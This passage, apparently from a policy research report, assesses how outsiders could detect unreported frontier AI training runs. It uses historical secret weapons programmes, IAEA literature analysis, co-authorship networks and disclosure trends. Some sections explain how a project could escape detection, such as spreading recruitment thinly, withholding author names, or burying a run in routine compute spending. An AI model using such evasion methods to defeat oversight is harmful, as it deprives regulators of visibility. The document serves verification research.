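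Wellerstein points to poor coordination among the German groups, a badly compromised foreign intelligence service, and the physicists' belief that they were ahead of everyone else. That belief would have weakened the effect of any evidence to the contrary. If a sign is 10 times as likely when a secret bomb project exists as when it doesn't, someone who had put the chance of a project at 30 per cent should raise it to 81 per cent, but someone who started at 1 per cent should raise it to only 9 per cent. The Farm Hall evidence is incomplete, though. Only an English translation survives, several of the scientists said little, and some may have known about the microphones.

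The Germans eventually asked about the American nuclear programme, but they asked late and asked the wrong questions. In February 1945, FBI director J. Edgar Hoover reported that a German agent's radio station under FBI control had received an inquiry from Germany about where the Americans produced heavy water and which laboratories handled large quantities of uranium. Wellerstein thinks whoever asked was trying to build a reactor and did not know that the Americans already had enormous ones that used carbon instead of heavy water.

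American officials also tried to mislead the Germans. In a comment on Wellerstein's article, Stan Norris describes a June 1944 decision by General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project. Groves's security staff wanted to have captured German agents report that no atomic research was taking place. Groves preferred a message naming a few people at universities who had nothing to do with the project, because a small academic effort seemed more believable than none. Wellerstein replied that well-coordinated German scientists should have asked why Fermi was missing. A cover story like this can explain a lack of news, but it must also explain why well-known scientists have disappeared from view.

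### The Soviet bomb as seen from the West

After the war, many Western officers and politicians expected the Soviet Union to need many years to build a bomb. Many scientists disagreed, according to the review of Holloway's book, because they had met Soviet physicists before political repression cut off nearly all personal contact in 1937. Published work supported them. TIME's *Russian Manhattan Project* describes a RAND study of papers from 1939 and 1940, which concluded that Soviet nuclear physics was as advanced as any in the world.

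Old friendships and old papers showed what Soviet physicists were capable of, but not how far the bomb project had advanced. The project grew from at most about 1,000 people in early 1945 to more than 600,000 in 1951, most of them in mining and construction. Yet Holloway explains in *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* (1996) that the United States knew very little about its progress in the late 1940s. The Naval Research Laboratory detected the first Soviet test, in August 1949, with a long-range monitoring system that had only just become ready. Holloway thinks the test might have remained secret without that system.

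### Biopreparat and its civilian cover

The Soviet Union hid its biological weapons programme inside civilian science instead of withdrawing it. In April 1972 it signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which has banned states from developing or producing such weapons since coming into force in March 1975. In 1973 it created Biopreparat, an organisation that appeared to make pharmaceuticals. According to *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, the programme had five military facilities and nearly 50 other institutes and factories, which worked under the cover of Biopreparat, the Academy of Sciences, and the ministries of health and agriculture.

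Estimates of Biopreparat's workforce reach 65,000, but that figure is disputed and includes many people who did not know the purpose of their work. The Federation of American Scientists counts 1,000 to 2,000 experts on deadly pathogens among its scientists. If all 65,000 had known the secret, even Grimes's lowest leak rate would have given the programme only about a 2 per cent chance of staying secret from 1975 to 1989. Either far fewer people knew, or Soviet insiders were much less likely to talk than the people in his three cases.

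Vladimir Pasechnik's career shows how well the cover worked. According to his obituary in The Guardian (2001), the defence ministry offered him a biotechnology laboratory in 1974, with an unlimited budget and the chance to recruit 400 of the best scientists. Officially, the laboratory worked on vaccines and crop protection to help Soviet microbiology compete with the West. Pasechnik did not realise he was working on weapons until the laboratory was running. Even Biopreparat's managers were not cleared to know about the highest-level decisions.

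A laboratory with this sort of cover can publish some of its work without revealing the secret part. A foreign microbiologist would expect a vaccine institute to publish papers on vaccines, so those papers are almost no help in judging whether it also makes weapons. Too few papers from 400 well-funded scientists would be more revealing, but an outsider would have to know the laboratory's staff numbers and budget to notice.

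Contact with foreign scientists could even spread a cover story. In 1979 an anthrax outbreak killed at least 64 people in the city of Sverdlovsk. The United States suspected an accident at a military laboratory, but Soviet officials blamed infected meat. In 1988 Soviet physicians with first-hand knowledge of the patients travelled to the United States and presented the Soviet explanation to American scientists. Some found it plausible, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, a leading opponent of biological weapons. President Boris Yeltsin later acknowledged a military cause, and Meselson's own team found that the victims had inhaled anthrax from a military site.

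Insiders finally exposed the programme. Pasechnik defected to Britain in October 1989 during a trip to France. He had directed one of Biopreparat's four major research institutes (University of Maryland, 2013) and could describe the system in detail. The British and American governments had suspected that a programme existed, but the Federation of American Scientists says that he revealed an effort ten times larger than their intelligence services had estimated.

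Ken Alibek, born Kanatjan Alibekov, defected in the autumn of 1992. He had been Biopreparat's deputy director and had run one of its largest production plants, so his account covered manufacturing as well as research. Western officials could check it against what Pasechnik had told them in 1989. They had not published Pasechnik's account, and Britain and the United States first raised the matter with Moscow in private, so most biologists abroad did not learn of the programme until some time after the two governments did.

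### A technician's photographs and an exile group's announcement

Israel's nuclear weapons were an open secret long before Mordechai Vanunu described them. American scientists visited the reactor at Dimona repeatedly in the 1960s and reported no weapons work, because their hosts kept them away from an underground plant that separated plutonium. The CIA nevertheless believed by 1974 that Israel had produced nuclear weapons, though outsiders knew much less about the size of the arsenal.

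Vanunu worked at Dimona as a technician for about nine years and secretly took some 60 photographs there. After losing his job in 1985, he took them to the *Sunday Times* in London. The newspaper had nuclear scientists question him and examine the pictures before publishing his account in October 1986. The scientists estimated that Israel might have enough plutonium for 100 to 200 weapons, several times more than most earlier estimates. Others have argued that the reactor could not have produced so much. The photographs made it hard to deny that the plant existed, but they didn't show how much plutonium it had produced. By the time the story appeared, Israeli agents had lured Vanunu to Rome and abducted him. An Israeli court sentenced him to 18 years in prison.

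In August 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exiled opposition group, announced that Iran was building a secret nuclear facility at Natanz. The group gave the correct location but described the site as a plant for making reactor fuel. That December, private analysts used satellite images to identify it as a probable uranium enrichment plant. International inspectors visited in February 2003 and found more than 100 centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, already in place.

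The group attributed its information to sources inside Iran. Some journalists have reported that a foreign intelligence service supplied it, and American officials said they had already known about the site. Natanz is therefore uncertain evidence that insiders can expose secret programmes. The case also raised a legal question similar to the one about the timing of AI notifications. Iran argued that its agreement with the inspectors required it to declare a new plant only 180 days before nuclear material arrived. On that reading, building Natanz in secret was not necessarily a breach, although inspectors found that Iran had failed to report other nuclear work.

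### Comparing the programmes

The table lists the five programmes. Its headcounts include many people who did not know what they were working on. The periods of secrecy depend on what counts as the start of a programme and on who had to learn of it before it was no longer secret.

| Programme | Approximate insiders | Years hidden | What colleagues abroad noticed | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
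| American and British atomic bomb | Nearly 129,000 at the American peak; far fewer knew the purpose | About 4 from the public (1941–45); a few months from Moscow | Missing fission papers; no response to Flyorov's discovery | Spies, to Moscow; the bombing of Hiroshima, to everyone else |
| Soviet atomic bomb | 1,000 or fewer in early 1945; over 600,000 in 1951 | About 7 (1942–49) | The ability of Soviet physicists, but little about their progress | Long-range detection of the first test |
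| Soviet biological weapons | Up to 65,000 (disputed) | About 14 from Western governments, counted from 1975 | A suspicious anthrax outbreak, which some accepted as natural | Pasechnik and Alibek |
| Israeli nuclear weapons | About 2,700 at Dimona, of whom 150 could enter the secret plant (Vanunu's figures) | About 20 (disputed, since the CIA had concluded earlier that weapons existed) | Visiting American scientists found no weapons work | Vanunu's photographs and testimony |
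| Iranian enrichment at Natanz | Unknown | About 2 for the site; about 18 for the wider enrichment effort | No well-known warning from scientists | An exile group (its source is disputed), then satellite images and inspectors |

Only in the first case did a scientist abroad correctly infer a hidden programme from his colleagues' behaviour, and he could not tell how large it was or what it had achieved. Spies or defectors supplied those details in the American, British and Soviet biological cases, and Vanunu did so for Israel. The Soviet bomb is the main exception, because a nuclear explosion leaves traces that instruments can detect thousands of kilometres away. Developers can complete a training run and store the model without leaving any such traces.

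Like Grimes's three scandals, these programmes all came to light, so they probably make secrets look easier to uncover than they are. South Africa built six nuclear bombs and dismantled them before President F. W. de Klerk disclosed the programme in 1993. Other governments had suspected it, but they might still have no confirmation if South Africa had kept quiet. An AI developer that abandons a failed training run has even less to dismantle.

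Flyorov's method would also be harder to use on AI. In early 1939 only two groups were doing the decisive experiment on fission neutrons, and physicists had published freely until shortly before the silence began. An AI analyst has to follow thousands of researchers, many of whom work for companies that have withheld results for years. A large run also may not depend on a new discovery that someone would otherwise publish. A team could use familiar methods with more chips, which would not create a silence like the one Flyorov noticed.

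All five programmes belonged to states, so they are a better guide to covert runs than to runs a company keeps quiet. Pasechnik had to leave his country to speak safely, and Vanunu went to prison. Neither could have expected help from an authority at home, because each would have been reporting to the government that ran the programme.

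## Studies that search the scientific literature for hidden programmes

When Flyorov read the American journals, he could compare them only with what he expected to find. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries use nuclear material for peaceful purposes, can compare scientific papers with a written declaration from each government it inspects. Its analysts read the papers to see whether the declaration leaves anything out. Other researchers have tried to find nuclear programmes from patterns in thousands of papers, without a declaration to check. Similar methods now exist for tracking people who write AI papers.

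### How inspectors use published papers

Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, a government must tell the IAEA what nuclear material it holds and supply the designs of the facilities that handle it. For decades, inspectors concentrated on these declared sites, using visits, seals and cameras. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) describes how this system largely missed Iraq's clandestine programme, discovered in 1991, because Iraq used undeclared sites. In response, the IAEA drew up the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access in countries that accept it. The protocol also requires a government to describe its research on the nuclear fuel cycle, the steps from uranium ore to spent fuel, even if the research uses no nuclear material.

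A paper can contradict a declaration of this kind. Suppose a government states that none of its laboratories studies plutonium separation, but three of its chemists publish measurements of how well a solvent extracts plutonium. The agency can ask the government to explain and then ask to visit the laboratory. The paper only has to reveal a discrepancy that inspectors can check, not prove a violation.

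Analysts also look at who wrote the papers. *IAEA, PNNL Discuss Analytical Models for Nonproliferation* (Tabirian, 2015) reports a talk in which IAEA analyst Regine Schuler said the agency extracts authors, titles and affiliations from technical papers and uses software to find clusters of links among them. An undeclared institute whose staff regularly publish with reactor engineers would stand out in such an analysis, even if none of its papers did individually.

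### The Egyptian case

In 2004 the agency's analysts found openly published papers by current and former staff of Egypt's Atomic Energy Authority that pointed to work missing from Egypt's declarations. The papers covered uranium extraction and conversion, the irradiation of uranium in a reactor, and reprocessing, which means chemically separating useful elements from irradiated material. Inspectors visited the authority's research centre at Inshas, near Cairo, and in February 2005 the agency's director general reported the results to its governing board.

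The inspectors confirmed several omissions in Egypt's declarations. According to the newspaper Dawn, which quoted the report, Egypt had failed since 1982 to declare 67 kilograms of an imported uranium compound used in enrichment. It had also failed to report experiments in which scientists irradiated natural uranium and thorium, and to provide design information for a plant that could be used to make plutonium. Egypt replied that it had been unsure of its obligations, particularly for small quantities of material used in research.

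The board did not find Egypt in non-compliance or refer it to the UN Security Council. *Exposing Nuclear Non-Compliance* discusses the case alongside a similar one in South Korea, and criticises the lack of a settled distinction between non-compliance and a minor oversight in reporting more than 35 years after the agency adopted its model agreement.

A commentary by the Carnegie Endowment (2009) was also critical. Egypt's Atomic Energy Authority had told the agency in 2004 that it lacked the legal power to control all nuclear material and activities in the country, but the director general's report did not mention this. Inspectors later found particles of highly enriched uranium in Egypt. The commentary compared them with similar particles in Iran, which had come from illicit trade with Pakistan and were connected with undeclared enrichment. The comparison raised suspicion about Egypt but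 did not establish where its particles came from.

The papers led inspectors to real undeclared work within months, so Egypt is the best evidence that reading the literature can succeed. However, the scientists who wrote them were not hiding anything. A government running a weapons programme would probably have stopped them from publishing, so the case is better evidence about careless or confused reporting than about deliberate concealment.

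A regulator could make the same comparison for AI if developers had to declare their runs. If a company's researchers published a paper on a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the European Commission had received no notification of it, the Commission could ask why. The reason might be that the company never placed the model on the European market. An outside analyst couldn't make the comparison without the confidential notifications.

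### Looking for patterns in thousands of papers

Researchers who have no declaration to check usually treat the literature as a network. In a co-authorship network, each author is a point, and a line joins any two who have written a paper together. An author's degree is their number of co-authors. Betweenness measures how often the author lies on the shortest path between two others. A chemist with only two co-authors has a low degree, but has a high betweenness if one co-author works at a reactor institute, the other works at a university, and nobody else connects the two places. A co-citation network joins two papers when a third cites both, so it groups papers by subject even if their authors have never met.

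In *Analyzing scientific networks for nuclear capabilities assessment* (2012), Miray Kas, Alla Khadka, William Frankenstein and colleagues used network analysis to assess countries' nuclear capabilities. Early studies of this kind were based mainly on English-language records and the links between papers, and less on the content of the newest papers.

Later researchers tried to fill these gaps. Chatterjee, Thomas and colleagues (2023), at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, argued that centrality measures such as degree and betweenness describe only the shape of a network, and added measures of how influence spreads through it over time. *Learning Global Proliferation Expertise Evolution Using AI-Driven Analytics and Public Information* describes a much larger system that combined nine streams of public data, some in languages other than English. It turned four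 terabytes of text into graphs of what specialists work on and whom they work with. The system helps an analyst explore expertise as it develops, but its designers left prediction to future work.

*Early Inference of Nuclear Technology-Directed Research Activities of Authors from Scientific Publications* (2024), also from the Pacific Northwest laboratory, does attempt prediction. It treats an author's papers as a series of choices and uses inverse reinforcement learning to infer the goal that would best explain them. It then uses Bayes' theorem to update the probability of each possible goal as new papers appear. For example, if a physicist published in turn on neutron behaviour, fuel cladding and coolant flow, each paper would make it more likely that the goal was to build a reactor.

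The laboratory's researchers tried their method on 29,196 records from Scopus, a large database of publications, in a case study of a civil nuclear capability. They call the result a proof of concept and concede that papers usually reveal a nuclear development only after the fact, and that the evidence is sparse and mixed with signs of other activities.

None of these studies claims to have found a programme that was still secret. A civil capability is much easier to detect, because its developers have good reason to publish their progress. A physicist on a weapons project might publish nothing, or publish papers that fit a harmless goal, as a scientist at one of Biopreparat's vaccine institutes could have done. The method has not been tested on hidden programmes, so nobody knows how many it would miss or how many false alarms it would raise.

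NTI's *Signals in the Noise*, on machine learning and public information, suggests that a country seeking nuclear weapons may one day be unable to evade detection. The published tests don't support that hope yet. Allison and Herzog are less optimistic. They point out that a state can assemble a weapon in small laboratories, so inspectors have long concentrated on the production of nuclear material, which needs large plants or gives off detectable emissions. They also expect AI models to replace some of the skilled people a weapons programme needs. If so, analysts would have fewer specialists whose papers they could follow.

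### How large a silence has to be

Publication silence is harder to use than a revealing paper because many researchers publish nothing in an ordinary year. Suppose an analyst tracks 10,000 authors, of whom 20 per cent, or 2,000, are normally silent. A hidden project recruits 200 of the 10,000 and stops them from publishing. About 40 would have been silent anyway, so the project adds 160 silent authors, bringing the total to 2,160.

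If the authors act independently, the number of silent ones varies by chance with a standard deviation of √(10,000 × 0.2 × 0.8), or 40. The extra 160 therefore put the total four standard deviations above expectation. Chance alone would produce an excess that large in only about one year in 30,000, which looks like excellent evidence.

The calculation assumes that the analyst knows the normal rate exactly. An unrelated rise in the rate from 20 to 22 per cent would add 200 silent authors, more than the whole project does. A database that is slow to add new papers could cause such a rise, as could a large employer that starts reviewing manuscripts more strictly. Authors also tend to publish in teams, so one abandoned paper silences several people at once. The table shows how these two complications weaken the evidence.

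| Assumption about ordinary years | Standard deviation, in authors | Strength of the 160 extra silences |
|---|---|---|
| The rate is always 20% and authors are independent | 40 | 4.0 standard deviations |
| The rate is always 20%, but authors publish or fall silent in teams of five | 89 | 1.8 |
| Authors are independent, but the rate itself varies with a standard deviation of two percentage points | 204 | 0.8 |

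In the last case, ordinary variation would produce at least 160 extra silent authors in more than one year in five. The hidden project would have to recruit about 1,000 of the 10,000 authors to stand out by four standard deviations again. Tracking more people would not help, because the drift would grow with the number of authors while the project stayed the same size. With 100,000 authors, a rise of two percentage points in the silent share would add 2,000 silent authors, and the project would still add only 160.

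An analyst can do better by looking at small groups. Suppose a specialty has 50 active researchers, of whom ten are silent in a normal year, and the project recruits 30 of them. The number of silent researchers rises to about 34, which is more than eight standard deviations above normal (one standard deviation is 2.8 researchers). Even if the normal rate of silence had doubled to 40 per cent, 34 would still be four standard deviations above the expected number. The analyst can also compare the group with neighbouring specialties, since a slow database or a poor year for conferences should affect them all.

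Searching many groups produces false alarms. If the analyst divided the 10,000 authors into 200 groups of 50, about one group would have 18 or more silent members in an ordinary year by chance. Chance would not explain a group with 34, but the calculation can't show whether its members joined a secret project or an ordinary employer that restricts publication. A cluster is therefore a reason to look more closely at the people in it and their employer.

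A project also doesn't have to recruit in clusters. If it took one person from each of the 200 groups, it would add less than one silent author per group on average, and no group would stand out. Training a large AI model takes several different skills, many of them common in the industry, so managers could spread their recruitment this way.

### Telling one author from another

All these counts depend on a database that matches papers to the right people. *Accuracy Assessment of OpenAlex and Clarivate Scholar ID with an LLM-Assisted Benchmark* (Zhao and Chen, 2025) explains that this is difficult because many researchers share a name, journals abbreviate names differently, and spellings vary. Personal identifiers would solve the problem, but many researchers have not registered for them. The problem is especially serious for Chinese authors, many of whom have identical names.

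Wrongly splitting or merging author records can mislead a search for researchers who have stopped publishing. If a database splits one person's papers between two records, the older record can make it look as though the person has stopped publishing. Splitting 2 per cent of the records in the example would add about 160 such authors, the same number as the hidden project. If the database merges two people's records, one of them can join a secret project unnoticed because the other's papers keep the shared record active.

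Mistakes of this kind occur in OpenAlex, a free catalogue of research that many analysts use. *Significant errors in author information* (Augustyn, May 2026) reported that one version of its data listed an author named Miaosen Pang as "Marion Pang", and that the author's record seemed to include a biomedical researcher's work. OpenAlex's *When affiliation errors become a research security problem* warns people who screen researchers for security reasons that a profile may contain someone else's papers or a wrong affiliation. A search can also miss an institution altogether if the catalogue has no proper record of it.

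### What author tracking has shown about DeepSeek

The most detailed study of an AI developer's authors is *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025), a Hoover Institution paper on the Chinese company whose R1 model attracted worldwide attention in January 2025. Of the 223 people named on DeepSeek's first five papers, Zegart and Johnston found 211 in OpenAlex and reconstructed the careers of 201 from the affiliations listed there.

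Of the 201 people, 111 had only ever had Chinese affiliations. Another 49 had been affiliated with an American institution at some point, 31 of them for just one year. These 49 were spread across 65 American institutions, none of which had hosted more than three of them. As Zegart and Johnston point out, nobody at any one institution could see the scale of the exchange. Judging by these figures, few of DeepSeek's staff had close former colleagues in the United States who might hear about their work.

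The study also used citation counts to measure experience. Half of the DeepSeek researchers in OpenAlex had at least 249 citations, although press accounts had described them as young and untested. The median was 501 for the 31 people who had contributed to all five papers, and 338 for the 265 authors listed for OpenAI's o1 model.

Such figures can overstate what an analyst could have known about a team at an earlier date. In June 2026 the Hoover Institution published an update that added two more papers, the latest from April 2026. It is the newest large dataset on an AI developer's authors and covers 356 people, 271 of them with known affiliations. The median number of citations rose from 249 to 681, partly because other researchers cited DeepSeek's 2025 work. Some of the evidence of the team's quality therefore appeared only after its models had made the team famous.

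The broad pattern of careers hardly changed, with 53.5 per cent of researchers having only Chinese affiliations, compared with 55.2 per cent a year earlier. Such a stable result is useful for judging where a country's AI researchers train. The 2025 data look less reliable for individuals. The American affiliations include Boston Children's Hospital, a cancer centre in Texas and a charity for infants, which suggests that OpenAlex had merged some DeepSeek researchers with other people of the same name. Wenfeng Liang, DeepSeek's founder, is recorded as moving repeatedly between China and the United States, although his known career was in China. Zegart and Johnston's figure of 49 people with American experience may therefore well be too high.

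Author lists can also give a false impression of a company's growth. DeepSeek's first paper, in January 2024, had 86 authors, and its V3 paper, in December, had 197. But the first paper also named 53 people in business, compliance, data annotation and design without counting them as authors, and 40 of them became authors on later papers. Part of the apparent growth was therefore a change in who was counted as an author. An outsider estimating how many people know about a project would need to allow for such changes.

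Both Hoover studies began with names that DeepSeek had chosen to publish, so they didn't have to identify the company among thousands of possible employers. They also couldn't include researchers whom the company had left off every paper. If a developer stops naming its researchers, as several leading ones have to varying degrees, there is much less data for this method to use. A state institute running a covert project could withhold the names from the start.

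In a May 2024 paper, DeepSeek named 156 contributors to its V2 model and said it had trained the model on 8.1 trillion tokens, with 21 billion parameters active for each token. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, that is about 10²⁴ FLOP. An analyst could have concluded that summer that DeepSeek had the staff and skill for a larger run, but could not have learned from the paper when that run would start, how large it would be, or whether it was already under way. DeepSeek described the larger model, V3, in December, and training it took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

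## How much frontier AI research outsiders can still see

DeepSeek published enough about V2 for any reader to calculate the size of the training run. Most frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, no longer publish such figures. Outsiders can notice that researchers have stopped publishing only if those researchers normally publish, so how useful a researcher network is depends on how open these companies usually are.

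### A growing literature by people without large clusters

AI researchers as a whole still publish a great deal. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey by a Stanford University institute, counts about 258,000 English-language AI publications in 2024, up from 102,000 in 2013. Among papers with a recorded employer, universities produced 68 per cent and companies 11.5 per cent. But companies build nearly all the notable models. Epoch AI's hand-picked list of such models includes 95 from 2025, of which companies alone produced 87 and universities alone produced one. Someone who follows the AI literature is therefore reading mostly about work that doesn't need a large computing cluster.

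These counts are approximate. The full Stanford report lists 50 American and 30 Chinese notable models for 2025, while the web version, Stanford HAI's *Research and Development*, lists 59 and 35, probably because Epoch AI keeps adding models. National publication figures are even less reliable. The American share of AI papers fell by three percentage points in 2024, but the share with no identifiable country rose to 39 per cent, which Stanford HAI attributes to changes in the database. An analyst could easily mistake missing affiliations for a drop in American papers.

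Among each year's 100 most cited AI papers, the number written by companies alone fell from 19 in 2022 to six in 2024. Google's name appears on seven of the 2024 papers, so it must have written at least one with a university or another partner outside industry. Citations take time to build up, and these figures cover only influential papers, not everything companies present at conferences.

The clearest account of a change in publication policy is an April 2025 Financial Times report on Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Current and former researchers told the newspaper that the laboratory had tightened its review of papers and imposed a six-month embargo on "strategic" ones about generative AI. The company replied that its teams could still publish. If a team needed three months after a training run to write up a new method, a six-month embargo would mean the paper appeared nine months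 after the run.

AI conferences have grown so large that an outsider would have to look for particular people by name to notice who is missing. Total attendance at the main AI conferences in 2025 was about 101,000, including online participants, according to Stanford HAI. NeurIPS, the largest, accounted for 26,000.

### From a research paper to a system card

OpenAI's own documents show how much technical detail has disappeared. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), Tom Brown and colleagues gave GPT-3's number of parameters (175 billion), the amount of training text (300 billion tokens), and the sources of that text with the weight of each. They reported total training compute of 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP, which a reader can check with the rule of six operations per parameter per token. They also named the type of chip, credited Microsoft with providing the cluster, and listed what each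 of the 31 authors contributed.

The GPT-4 report of 2023 was long, but *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), a comparison of the two models and their successors, notes that it omitted the architecture, the parameter count, the hardware, the training compute, and how OpenAI built the dataset and trained the model. OpenAI cited competition and safety as its reasons. It said it had predicted GPT-4's final score on its training task from models that used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute, but readers who knew neither amount could not work out GPT-4's compute from that ratio. The report listed 287 contributors, about nine times as many names as GPT-3's author list, so outsiders learned more about who had worked on GPT-4 than they had for GPT-3, but much less about the training run.

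OpenAI has documented its later models, including the GPT-5 series, in scattered launch posts, model pages and system cards. A system card describes a model's tested abilities, risks and safeguards. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* argues that researchers can no longer tell whether an improvement came from a larger training budget, better data, more work after pre-training, or the software tools around the model. An outsider who sees a much better model therefore can't conclude that the company did a new large training run.

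Stanford HAI reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training times for several of their most resource-intensive models. Developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without the training code. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, and Google released its documentation for Gemini 2.5 late.

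Missing figures can also distort a trend. The largest developers have stopped reporting parameter counts. Reported counts have stayed near one trillion for three years, which could suggest that models have stopped growing, even though independent estimates of training compute have kept rising.

Analysts make those estimates in three main ways. They can multiply the number of chips by their speed and the length of the run, or apply the six-operations rule to the sizes of the model and its training dataset. If they know too little for either method, they can compare the model's test scores with those of models whose compute they know. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) notes that even a rough dataset size helps indicate compute, though developers train many versions of a model and may release only the last.

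Epoch AI has used such methods to identify 33 publicly disclosed models that it estimates took at least 10²⁵ FLOP. For image and video models, which have no standard tests, its analysts looked at user preferences and how much computing power the developer had. These methods don't find a model that nobody outside the developer has seen. Only the first of the three could work before release, and it requires someone to know which chips the developer is using and for how long.

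### What the Transparency Index measures

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 questions about their flagship models. The questions cover inputs such as data and computing (34), the model itself (30), and its distribution and use (36). Seven companies prepared their own disclosures, and the researchers searched public documents for the other six. Two people scored each answer separately and agreed 89 per cent of the time. The companies could then contest the results or supply more information, and scores rose by nearly ten points on average.

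The average score was 40.69 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 in 2023. Mistral lost 37 points, Meta 29, OpenAI 14, Google six, Anthropic five and Amazon two. But the researchers had replaced or revised most of the questions, leaving only nine unchanged and adding 55 new ones. They also made some stricter, so part of the fall reflects a harder test.

Other evidence suggests that disclosure did decline. In 2024 the Israeli company AI21 Labs reported the compute used to train its model, 6 × 10²³ FLOP, and estimates of the energy used and the resulting emissions. In 2025 it reported none of these. *Misinformation by Omission* (2025) examined 754 notable models from 2010 to early 2025 for information about their environmental impact, including training compute, and found that developers disclosed less over time.

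Companies scored lowest on inputs, which someone looking for a hidden run would most want to know about. They gave satisfactory answers to an average of 9.2 of the 34 questions about inputs. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each did so for at most three, and Mistral and Midjourney for none. The only fact that most companies disclosed was who provided their computing. Nine of the 13 did, which tells outsiders whose data centres to watch.

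IBM satisfied all 34, but its answers cover only one released model. A company could describe one model completely while secretly training another. The most relevant questions are how a company divides its computing among teams, and how much it used for research as well as the final run. If those figures left a large amount of computing unexplained, an analyst might suspect a hidden run.

However, a large gap between a company's total spending on research computing and the amount spent on final training runs for its released models is normal. The Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their research computing spending when they were preparing to go public. Epoch AI compared these figures with estimates for their released models and found that the final training runs accounted for only a minority of the spending at both companies. The rest could include experiments, failed attempts and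 unreleased models.

### Why a company's silence is weak evidence

Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a university group has joined a hidden training run. If such groups stop publishing in 60 per cent of cases when they join one and in 5 per cent of cases otherwise, a halt in publishing would raise that probability to 39 per cent. A company that restricts nearly all its papers might publish nothing in 95 per cent of cases when it has a hidden run and in 90 per cent of cases when it doesn't, so a lack of papers would raise the probability from 5 to only 5.3 per cent.

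Confidentiality terms have a similar effect on conversation. AI companies, like other technology firms, normally require employees to keep unreleased work secret, even after they leave. The terms usually cover the existence of a project as well as its technical details, so an engineer's refusal to discuss her work doesn't show whether it is an ordinary product or an unreported training run. Because careful employees say nothing, outsiders hear disproportionately from people who are careless, angry or not close enough to the project to have been warned.

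Job advertisements are one of the few things companies still publish about their plans. In March 2026, *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026) classified the open positions at OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. Sales and related work was the largest category at OpenAI (28 per cent) and Anthropic (31 per cent). Research made up 7 per cent of positions at OpenAI and 12 per cent at Anthropic.

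The job advertisements revealed some unreleased products. OpenAI had 15 openings for a consumer device, and the descriptions mentioned a camera, battery power and a custom chip, which pointed to something new because AI companies rarely need those skills. A large training run, by contrast, mostly needs people the company is always trying to hire. OpenAI's 21 openings in chip design made up 3 per cent of its total, which implies about 700 openings in all and about 50 in research. Twenty openings for a hidden run could easily pass for normal growth among these. Denain and Hutcheson also caution that one listing may lead to ten hires or none.

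Moves between companies are just as hard to interpret. California, where many frontier developers are based, generally doesn't enforce contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor. When Meta recruited a group of OpenAI researchers in the summer of 2025, the obvious explanation was that it wanted to catch up, but it could have made the same hires to prepare for a run it never intended to announce.

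### Fewer places to look

Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* attributes the most powerful systems to a handful of companies and research laboratories. This makes the outsider's task easier in one respect, because an analyst can closely follow their buildings, advertisements and senior staff, which would be impossible with thousands of possible developers.

How much this helps depends on the size of the run. Under the earlier assumptions, a run of 10²⁸ FLOP lasting 96 days would need the equivalent of three million H100s and cost about $14 billion. Stanford HAI puts the world's AI computing capacity at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, so such a run would use more than a sixth of it. Very few organisations could attempt that, and the purchases alone would attract attention.

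A run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the size in New York's law, needs only 30,000 H100s and about $140 million. Many organisations could afford this, and plenty of suitable chips are outside the leading companies. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of the world's operational AI computing at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the laboratories at Google and Meta together probably used less than half. Most of the rest presumably serves ordinary customers, but half of the 17.1 million chips would make about 285 clusters of 30,000.

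Such a run could also go unnoticed in a leading company's normal spending, even if outsiders knew which company to watch. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. A run costing $140 million would be about 1.4 per cent of that quarter's spending.

Concentration probably helps more through personal contact. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, for example, and staff at the leading companies can organise across company lines. The think tank IFP describes a July 2026 letter in which more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers asked the American government to support international work on controlling the pace of automated AI research. Signing a public letter is very different from revealing an employer's secrets, but the letter shows that concerns can spread through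 the profession, as technical gossip does.

An analyst with such contacts at five companies will probably hear of many unannounced runs, because those companies train models constantly. The analyst would still find it difficult to tell which runs were unreported, since a friend at a rival company is unlikely to know what the developer has told the authorities.

### China: open models, restricted contacts

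Chinese developers often release their models' parameters for anyone to download, along with technical reports. This open-weight approach lets outsiders examine a finished model directly, but developers can still withhold other information. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gives DeepSeek a score of 32 and Alibaba 26, both below the average. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* notes that the developers of DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen models and Meta's Llama released the parameters but not the training data.

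Job advertisements reveal some of what the technical reports omit. Wu, Denain and Ho (2026), in *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings*, examined six Chinese companies in June 2026. DeepSeek was recruiting for a data centre in Inner Mongolia, and MiniMax and Moonshot wanted people to help them acquire their own data centres. ByteDance wanted engineers who could use Nvidia's software and, for another post, preferred applicants who also knew Chinese chips. The advertisements revealed locations, suppliers and plans, but not how much computing power each company had or what it was training.

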